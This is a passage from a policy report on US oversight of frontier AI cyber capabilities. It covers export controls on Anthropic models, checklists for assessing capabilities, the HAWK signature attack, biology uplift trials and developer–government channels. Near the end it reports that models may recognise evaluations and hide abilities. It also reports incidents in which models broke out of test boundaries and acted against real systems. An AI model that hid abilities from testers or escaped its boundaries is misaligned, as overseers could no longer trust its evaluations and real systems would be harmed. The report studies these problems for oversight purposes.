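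Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The group included more than 100 institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later.

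Access has since become wider and more formal. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security skills through other cybersecurity companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it set up three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

- Defense Access is for ordinary security work, and individual researchers can apply as well as organisations.
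- Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission.
- Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows an organisation up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access.

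At each of these steps, the authority that came with critical-infrastructure status did little or nothing to control the model.

| Step in 2026 | Sector authority that applied | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release (April) | None | The company's own decision |
| Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn the banks (April) | Treasury's role as lead agency, towards the banks only | A meeting, which needs no special power |
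| White House opposes adding about 70 companies (April) | None publicly cited | Informal pressure and negotiation |
| Anthropic adds about 150 organisations (June) | None | The company's entry requirements, after talks with officials |
| Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | None | Export-control law |
| Commerce lets trusted US organisations back in (June) | None, though the group was defined by its work on critical infrastructure | An exemption from the export controls |
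| Anthropic introduces three tiers (October) | None over access | The company's rules, with government review at the top |

Designation did prove useful for deciding which defenders should get a powerful model first. Commerce and Anthropic both treated work on critical infrastructure as a reason to give an organisation access, and under the October rules an operator that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must show that it is listed in a sector registry. But designation gave nobody a say in whether Anthropic should release the model.

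### Whether the framework is already too broad

*Critical Risks*, written in early 2024 at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues by contrast that critical-infrastructure policy covers too much to be a good basis for targeted AI rules. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and bookbinding, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy. Some businesses may count towards more than one of them, which would inflate the total, but the sectors are still very broad.

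The sectors are broad because officials created them for sharing information, and for that purpose it is better to include too many companies than too few. The breadth becomes a problem when Congress attaches binding rules to the same sectors. The Mercatus paper predicts that agencies would struggle to set priorities, companies would not know whether a rule covered them, and a bill meant for a few vital systems could end up regulating most uses of AI. Its example is a 2023 Senate bill on AI in critical infrastructure, which would probably have covered driverless taxis because ride-sharing belongs to the transportation sector.

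The critical-infrastructure framework covers almost any industry, but it considers only the harm that might follow if something stopped working. Casinos and power stations are both included for that reason. A model that is dangerous because it works well would still be left out if more industries were added, so an official could not close the capability gap simply by declaring that such a model qualifies.

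The Mercatus critique therefore hardly narrows the gap, but it is a strong argument against filling it by broadening the definition. The long wait for a final rule under the 2022 incident-reporting law supports the concern about uncertainty. The paper proposes that Congress define a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure. That might improve rules for AI used inside power grids and pipelines, but it would not change the status of dual-use capabilities, for the same reason.

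### Whether the capability lies in the model

David Mussington, who ran CISA's infrastructure security division from 2021 to 2024, makes a more technical objection in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. In May 2026, the administration proposed vetting models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Mussington argues that this proposal targets the wrong point, because finding and exploiting flaws takes a chain of separate tasks and the model is only one component.

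Mussington thinks the most important component is the harness, the software that directs one or more copies of a model and checks their work. His main evidence is AgentFlow, a research project published in April 2026. The researchers put a mid-tier model that anyone can download into a well-designed harness and used it to search Google's Chrome browser for flaws. They found ten that were previously unknown, two of them critical, and Google confirmed all ten. Mussington concludes that people can already do three of the four stages of the work with freely available models, or soon could with modest effort, and that restricting Mythos does not affect them.

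The Firefox test counts against the strongest version of this view. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a new model, successes rose from 2 to 181, so the model clearly matters a great deal. AgentFlow shows that the harness does too. A sensible evaluator would test the model and harness together. Mussington makes a similar practical proposal, that developers should disclose which harnesses they have tried and what the model achieved in each.

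If his objection is right, a government gains less by controlling one company's model, since a determined attacker may be able to assemble something similar from free parts. The gap is also larger, because a downloadable model combined with open-source software may have no single developer for a government to designate, warn or restrain.

Mussington also complained that Glasswing served companies that already had excellent security, while small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals got nothing. He wanted lead agencies to help reach them. In June, apparently after he wrote this, Anthropic partly addressed the complaint by expanding Glasswing to include organisations in power, water and health care. A small utility might also benefit when its software supplier repairs a flaw. But a utility with no security staff could hardly use such a model itself, even if Anthropic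 offered it one.

He sees more room for government action on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and turbines. When he wrote, frontier models completed an average of only 1.3 of the 7 steps in realistic attack scenarios, and he suggests that the government move from monitoring to active defence once they reach 4. Newer models may well have passed the old average, so that number needs updating. Setting a threshold in advance is still a good idea because it gives officials time to prepare.

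### Whether other laws already cover the harm

A government with enough other powers doesn't need designation to cover every dangerous capability. Breaking into somebody else's computer is already a federal crime, with or without help from AI, so prosecutors can punish criminals within reach of US courts. The law is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors also use it mostly after an attack, and it imposes no general duty on a developer to test a model or limit who can use it.

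Existing regulators narrow the gap more, but unevenly. Bank supervisors can press banks to repair their systems faster, so a capability that mainly threatened banks might require little new law. Many water utilities and software maintainers have no regulator with comparable power over their security. A regulator that oversees the possible victims usually has no authority over the company that built the model.

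Export controls are the strongest candidate to fill the gap. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. This is strong evidence that the US government can stop a model.

The order's legality is less clear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order unprecedented. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone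 who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, so it is "a considerable stretch" to treat the answer as a release of the technology. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

Commerce would have a stronger legal case if a developer gave the weights themselves to a foreign national. Even with a sound legal basis, export controls would leave out a good deal. They concern foreign people and destinations, so they would not stop an American criminal from misusing a model in the United States, and they would have little bearing on a dangerous model that only a developer's American staff had used. Another weakness, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*, is that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be limited to private, one-off orders that leave other companies guessing what the government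 considers dangerous. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government asked OpenAI that same month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The June order also showed how such a power can go wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company checked whether other models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it. The Commerce bureau responsible for export controls had the power to stop a model, but the expertise to test one was in another office, CAISI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. But when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported.

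Export controls therefore narrow the gap considerably for weights that might go abroad, and perhaps for foreign customers if the courts accept the government's reading. They do much less about domestic misuse or capabilities known only to their developer.

### A checklist for a particular capability

These questions are for an official who has a specific capability in mind. If the answer to each of the first four is yes, the capability is in the gap and other laws have not already filled it. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the answer to all four would have been yes.

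1. **Could it do serious national harm while working as its user intends?** If a model that predicts failures in grid equipment is dangerous only when it is wrong, the energy sector's existing arrangements are the place to deal with it.
2. **Does it give an attacker much more than freely available tools do?** Test the model with a good harness, and compare it with weaker models that have one too. The findings in the Amazon report would fail here. A no can still mean that the danger is real, but restricting this one model will not reduce it much.
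3. **Do sector agencies lack power over whoever controls the capability?** To answer no, name the statute and the order that an agency could issue before any harm occurs. A seat on a council is not enough, and neither is authority over the likely victims.
4. **Do other laws leave important uses uncovered?** Check domestic users, foreign users, stolen weights and use inside the developer separately, since export controls may cover some of these and not others.
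5. **What would change the answers?** Set a date for looking again, and bring it forward if a developer trains a much stronger model or a comparable one becomes free to download.

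## Assessing one AI capability across several security domains

An official needs a cross-domain assessment to answer the checklist's questions about harm and freely available tools. This is a single judgement of what an AI capability means for several security fields together, such as cyber, biological, nuclear and military. It starts with what a model can do, then turns to the services and agencies involved.

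### Seven steps

1. Define the capability as a task that somebody could attempt. "Good at biology" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether a model helps a person with no laboratory experience complete a named procedure. The definition should include the user's skill, tools, budget and deadline.
2. Measure the model and its harness together, and record the cost and the failures as well as the successes.
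3. Estimate how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The comparison might be the same person with an internet search, an older model that anyone can download, or a hired expert. Researchers call the difference uplift.
4. Map it to the national critical functions it could affect. List separately any harm that would leave every function running, such as espionage.
5. Compare the gain to defenders. Ask who can use the capability first and how long a repair takes, since a flaw that a model finds in days may take years to remove.
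6. Set a threshold and attach an action to it. Officials should choose both before they see the result, and check that the test is sensitive enough to detect the threshold.
7. Fix a date for review.

Scientists and engineers can do the measuring, but how much added risk the country should accept is a political choice. Assessors should record that choice separately, so that people who disagree with it can still use the measurements.

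### Testing each domain, and the order that ended

The US government came closest to organising this kind of work in October 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). It divided the testing of frontier models among agencies by expertise.

| Domain | Responsible agency | What the memorandum ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, since renamed CAISI | Voluntary, unclassified tests before release, starting with at least two models within 180 days |
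| Offensive cyber operations | National Security Agency | The ability to run rapid classified tests, within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | Rapid testing, with a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model |
| Chemical and biological risks, using classified information | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | A plan for future tests within 210 days; a pilot project at Energy within 270 |

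Agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days of finishing a test. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the president on what the tests had found and whether any precautions had worked. This would have put most of the evidence in one office, which was a strength.

But the testing provisions did not direct anyone to combine a model's results into one judgement. A model with a moderate score in each of three fields might have raised no concern, even if an attacker could use all three abilities in the same operation. Testing before release also depended on developers' cooperation.

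The programme no longer has a presidential order behind it. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption. Agencies, including CAISI, can still test models, but the duties to share results within 30 days and report to the president every year lapsed with the Biden memorandum.

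NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Most of the surrounding text is about whether the systems the government uses are reliable and controllable, rather than what an attacker could do with a publicly sold model. Good methods could serve both purposes. The memorandum's public text doesn't assign anyone to test for biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, though the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. Executive Order 14409 adds a classified benchmark, but only for cyber capability.

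### Mapping a capability to national critical functions

After testers measure a capability, someone has to work out where it could cause harm. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes using CISA's national critical functions for this. CISA, or a research institution such as RAND, would draw up one list of the functions most exposed to failures of the AI they use and another of those most exposed to attacks that use AI. Payments could appear on both lists, because an intruder might corrupt a bank's fraud-detection model or use a different model to break into the bank.

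RAND had already done a similar assessment for climate change, examining how 27 functions might fare by 2030, 2050 and 2100 under two scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It found that public safety and water supply were most at risk, and that electricity distribution had the greatest potential to cause failures in other functions. An AI assessment could use the same method of picking the functions, identifying what would disrupt them and tracing how the damage would spread.

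Climate timescales are too long for AI, though. Ee and colleagues suggested starting with fewer than ten functions, looking 5 to 10 years ahead, and updating the work every one or two years. Starting small still makes sense, since a detailed study of water and payments would help an official more than a shallow study of all 55 functions. But the update interval now looks too long, because Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. Officials should revise the map after any important test result and reserve the yearly review for choosing which functions to cover.

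The same paper recommends a shared catalogue of ways people could use AI to attack others. It would be based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hackers' techniques that security teams use to look for holes in their defences. In 2023, MITRE's version for AI dealt mainly with attacks on models and had one general entry for misuse of a model against outsiders. A fuller catalogue would let an assessor link each technique to the functions it threatens. Ee and colleagues warn that its owners may need to restrict access, because attackers could use it too.

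A catalogue of attackers' techniques would leave out accidents. A map of the critical functions would show little about a rival's military advantage or the stability of nuclear deterrence, because those functions are domestic services.

### Comparing rivals as well as defences

Suppose the United States and China both acquire a model that can break a widely used cipher. The effect on each country depends on how much of its own traffic the cipher protects, how quickly it can switch to another cipher, and how much of the other country's traffic it has intercepted and stored. Net assessment is the practice of comparing rivals' overall strengths and weaknesses in this way, including how each side is likely to react.

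The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it for about four decades. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it. Marshall looked for lasting differences between rivals that the United States could exploit, instead of matching competitors' every move. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, apply this idea to AI in their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the advantage worth building is the ability to test AI systems properly, since everyone is already racing to make them more capable.

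In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed a federal Office of Global Competition Analysis, a civilian body that would have combined intelligence with commercial information to compare countries' technology. Their bill did not become law. Such an office could help with the third step, because uplift depends partly on what foreign governments can already do. NSPM-11 gives some of this work to the director of national intelligence, who must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. But the proposed office would not have tested models, and comparing whole countries takes too long to guide a decision about a model due for release next week.

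Other people want a single national security strategy for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, proposed one that combined deterring rivals from pursuing destabilising AI projects, keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competing economically. In 2026, some of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues urged the government to treat AI as a strategic environment that changes deterrence and the time available for decisions, not just as a tool to buy. NSPM-11 orders a narrower joint strategy for managing risk and setting baseline security practices for AI within the national security agencies.

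A single strategy could establish which risks matter most and who may accept them, which would make thresholds easier to set. It would help much less in finding out what a particular model can do, so I would put testing first if money or staff were short.

### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a standards contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it.

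The capability being assessed is finding a mathematical weakness in a scheme that experts have already examined, on a modest budget and without a specialist in charge. For HAWK, several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the supervising researcher gave only occasional project-management guidance and was not a specialist in lattices, the kind of mathematics HAWK relies on.

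The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but nobody had shown how to find one. On HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. The attack generally halves the effective key strength, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

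Anyone can check the result by running the code, but outsiders can't tell from one success how often such a search fails. The $100,000 was the cost of a successful attempt, but an attacker would want to know the average cost over all attempts, including those that found nothing.

The uplift was substantial, but smaller than experts' failure to find the attack themselves suggests. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack, thought only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week, although knowing that an attack existed would have made this easier. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), says that the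 attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and did not invent fundamentally new mathematics. The model mainly saved specialist labour, which is still worrying because many less popular schemes have never had much specialist attention.

This attack put no national critical function at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK. A comparable attack on a widely used signature scheme would threaten several at once. A criminal who could forge signatures might pass off malicious software as a genuine update or impersonate a bank, and a foreign intelligence service might use the same methods against a military supplier.

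Defenders gained the most from the discovery. NIST's contest is meant to find flaws before adoption, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the standards process. According to the blog post, this is an unusually good time for a powerful way of testing new quantum-resistant schemes to appear, because the world is just now choosing them. The balance between defenders and attackers would be very different for a scheme already built into millions of devices, because defenders would have to replace it everywhere, while a spy who found the flaw first could keep it secret.

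A sensible threshold would therefore depend on how widely a scheme is used. For example, if a model brought an attack on a widely used scheme within a government's budget, the developer would tell NIST and the National Security Agency before publishing anything. The attack on HAWK would fall below that threshold. Anthropic still gave it to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled how researchers should handle a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

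NIST should therefore have strong models attack every candidate before adopting it. The result does not show whether later models will break the schemes that banks and governments use today. Anthropic says the attack does not affect NIST's other quantum-resistant candidates, and according to the blog post, the ciphers that encrypt most data should hold up better than signature schemes. But Anthropic reports that language models could not break the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so officials should repeat the assessment with each major new model. CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic built with three universities, should make that easier.

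### The biology trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work, a very different capability. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless and is commonly used in gene therapy.

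The main measure was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters do not explain the result. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers on molecular cloning, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

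Unlike the HAWK work, this trial had a comparison group, so it measured uplift directly. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

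Other measures suggested a modest benefit. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, those with AI did so about six days sooner on average, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the data, estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times (range 0.74 to 2.62).

The results for work on a computer were much more alarming. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was available. The two studies are compatible, because a person may get an excellent answer from a model and still contaminate the cells. But an assessor who used only one of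 them would give a misleading account of "biological capability".

Mapping the trial's result to critical functions is difficult. A real biological attack could overwhelm medical care and public health services, and perhaps damage food production, but the trial covered only some of the steps toward one. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The trial also did not measure how much the AI might help defenders. The same help might speed up the work of a student or a vaccine laboratory, though a new vaccine would take far longer to reach the public than instructions would take to reach an attacker.

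The threshold for action determines how sensitive the test must be. Suppose officials decided to act if AI doubled novices' completion rate from 6.6 per cent. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, more than three times as many as this one had. Measuring progress through the intermediate stages would give early warning with fewer participants, because far more people get partway than finish.

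The trial is good evidence against claims that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists. Because it tested only novices, it does not show that those models were harmless in the hands of a trained biologist. It also cannot show much about later models, since participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on several related tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The right response is to fund larger trials that test new models and include some trained participants.

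### Where practitioners disagree

Officials cannot determine from measurements alone how much risk to accept, so it helps to know what people in the field think. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026. The institute had sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government.

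The sample was not representative, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with dangers from AI, supported the work. Only 16 per cent of respondents named cybersecurity as an area of expertise and 15 per cent named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so many of the answers reflect general policy experience.

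When respondents ranked their top three threats, 72 per cent included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. In open answers, many complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told it.

Respondents disagreed much more about thresholds. Asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for leading in AI, 35 per cent said less than 1 per cent, 26 per cent said 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too unsure to name a figure. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Between speed and safety, 38 per cent chose a balanced approach, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

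Experts disagree so widely that officials should not expect them to agree on a number for acceptable risk. It is probably more productive to agree on actions, such as whom to warn when a model can do a specified thing. The respondents were nearly unanimous on some actions, with 96 per cent saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

Respondents also saw different dangers in different domains. Among the 42 people who answered the cyber questions, 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 81 per cent thought it would improve every kind of defence they were asked about. Their fear was that AI would work well for an enemy. The 42 who answered the nuclear questions worried more about a country's own AI performing badly, and 62 per cent put mistaken or ambiguous warnings among their top three risks. A single capability score would hide this difference,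 because a better model might increase the cyber danger and reduce the nuclear one.

### How assessments fail

An assessment should have an entry for each security domain, even if the entry is "nobody has tested this", so that readers do not mistake a missing result for a reassuring one. Otherwise, officials may come to treat a model's cyber score as a measure of its overall danger, because cyber tests are relatively cheap and quick and a working exploit is hard to dispute. A specialised biology model could do badly on every hacking test and still deserve attention.

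Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models were at least six months old. Researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the tasks and laboratory and getting ethics approval in advance, then running a smaller trial whenever a much stronger model appears. Each published result should name the exact models tested and give an expiry date.

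A test can also miss a capability if the model does not try and the evaluator stops after the first attempt. In a second cryptography project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. At first Claude insisted that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it that models needed a good deal of prompting and repeatedly sent it back to the problem, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

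A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and respond by hiding an ability or acting more cautiously than it would with a customer. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Testers can make tasks resemble real work and compare the results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Neither method is foolproof, so if a model shows signs of recognising the test, a poor score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

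Testing can itself cause harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, disclosed in July and August 2026, in which models broke out of their intended boundaries and acted against real systems. Some of these incidents happened during cyber evaluations. They point out that it can be hard to tell a model's real tendencies from the effects of badly written test instructions. Assessors should therefore keep the instructions with the results, and have someone else check the test environment before running a dangerous task.

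Secrecy makes all these errors harder to catch, because outsiders can't correct a mistake they never see. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because the code ran. The AES attack required too much computation for anyone to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that the model had found in a week. A classified result may be just as hard to check, with far fewer people available to do it. There are still good reasons to classify a test that involves weapons, and a published test can leak into the next model's training data. A second team with security clearance, from an agency that did not design the test, should therefore repeat a sample of the work. The government could then publish the general method, the date and the models tested while keeping the dangerous details secret.

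## Setting up channels between AI developers and government

Most of the facts in a cross-domain assessment come from inside an AI company, but many of the people who need to act on them work for agencies, software makers and utilities. In April 2026, the Treasury secretary warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview at a hastily called meeting. Two weeks later, CISA still didn't have the model. A standing channel would settle in advance who calls whom, what they may say and what the law protects.

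### What the designers of a channel have to decide

A government agency that hosts a channel can compare a developer's report with classified intelligence and warn the likely victims. But developers will probably tell the agency less if they think a regulator will read their reports. They may tell a nonprofit run by its members more, though it sees classified intelligence only if an agency shares it. A federally funded research centre is a compromise, because it works for the government but doesn't regulate developers or compete with them.

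Who should be in a channel depends on the information it carries. A notice about a software patch should go to everyone who runs the software, but a description of what an unreleased model can attack might go to only a dozen named people, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

Information also has to travel both ways. Developers can report what their models can do, which software flaws the models have found, and who has tried to steal the weights. Officials can tell developers which companies foreign spies are targeting and how. Developers that never hear back will probably send fewer reports.

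Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). A council that meets every few months can plan for such an attack, but responding to one requires a separate list of people who can be reached at any hour.

Company lawyers will want to know what legal protection covers the conversation, and they have at least five areas of law to worry about.

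| Area of law | What can go wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Rivals who discuss safeguards or release dates appear to be agreeing not to compete | An exemption for security information |
| Public records | A competitor or journalist requests what the company gave an agency | An exemption from the Freedom of Information Act |
| Liability | A customer or regulator uses the report as proof that the company knew of a danger | Limits on lawsuits and on regulators' use of the report |
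| Trade secrets | An official or another member reveals how a model works | Penalties for officials and confidentiality agreements for members |
| Classification | Officials cannot tell a company's staff what they know | Security clearances, or a version of the warning that leaves out secret sources |

Protection in one row does not extend to the others. For example, the public can't attend a private meeting, but someone may still be able to request the documents a company left with the agency.

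### The forum that closed and the one that replaced it

For nearly two decades, the main US forum for companies and officials to meet was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security established in 2006. Companies in each sector chose their own representatives, who met officials in private. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington research institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies, explains that the council was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the council in March 2025, and nothing replaced it for almost 16 months.

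The clearest effect was on the oil and gas industry, which stopped giving the federal government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored the legal protections. CyberScoop reports that many other operators lost threat intelligence and support they relied on. Neither account connects the gap to a particular successful attack, so the evidence shows that companies shared less information but not how much harm resulted.

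Urgent warnings could still get through, as the Treasury secretary's meeting with the banks showed. Routine information sharing probably suffered more, because company lawyers have time to object to it.

CISA's staff cuts make it hard to isolate the effect of losing the council. Restoring legal protection makes a company willing to send a report, but agency staff still have to read it and respond. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships instead of creating new programmes. His view is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how many warnings went out late because of the cuts.

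DHS announced the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026. It has four kinds of council:

- Sector councils are for the owners and operators in the existing critical-infrastructure sectors.
- Cross-sector councils handle threats that affect several sectors at once, such as a newly found flaw in common software.
- Industry councils can take in businesses, such as cloud providers, that support many sectors without clearly belonging to one.
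- Regional councils cover operators in the same part of the country, who may face the same storms or wildfires.

The legal basis for ANCHOR-CI is section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary create advisory bodies and exempt them from the open-meetings law. The council will run for two years unless the secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. The old council was also exempt, although CyberScoop describes the exemption as a key difference between the two. The bigger change is CISA's control over who takes part.

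AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA has to post an agenda for each council meeting. The founding notice omits many other rules. Kelly Rae Murray writes in HSToday that the old charter covered ethics, record-keeping and meeting procedures, and that DHS will apparently put such rules in later bylaws. A developer should read those bylaws before sharing anything sensitive.

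AI developers have no reserved place in ANCHOR-CI, but CISA could approve an industry council for them or appoint individual companies to a cross-sector council. An industry council would suit problems that developers share, such as attempts to steal model weights. A cross-sector council would connect them with the hospitals and utilities that most need warnings. Neither is a good place to describe an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities in detail, because competitors and trade associations may be present.

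Murray, whose nonprofit hopes to take part in the new system, also doubts that companies can afford to join every relevant council. That is a bigger problem for a regional hospital than for a frontier developer.

### Information sharing centres, and the missing one for AI

Information sharing and analysis centres do more of the daily work. Most are nonprofits that an industry funds and runs. The 1998 Clinton directive encouraged the first ones. A bank that notices a new fraud campaign might send the attackers' web addresses to the financial industry's centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name and alert the other members. Competitors are willing to share this information because criminals who attack one of them will probably try the others next.

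The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI centre led by DHS. A year later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among AI labs, industry and government as something to build. The experts consulted for the paper evidently thought the work was unfinished, whatever progress DHS had made.

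An AI centre would have a difficulty that the banks' centre mostly avoids, because banks usually warn each other about outsiders, while an AI developer's most important warning may be about its own product. Telling rivals that its next model can break into power companies would reveal a commercial secret and prompt awkward questions from customers. The centre would therefore probably work best for sharing warnings about attempted thefts, poisoned training data and large-scale copying of models, where the developer is the victim.

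Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society through structured interviews and then a workshop. Participants ranked possible priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, below some cheaper measures such as a public library of security guidance.

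The paper discloses that some of its authors could profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND, where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the conclusions.

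The conflict of interest matters most for security-testing standards, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, because Irregular sells security testing. It matters much less for information sharing. A larger weakness is that the ranking reflects the opinions of about 20 selected people, and nobody measured whether sharing prevents attacks. The ranking is decent evidence that people close to the problem want better channels.

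### The 2015 law that protects cyber reports

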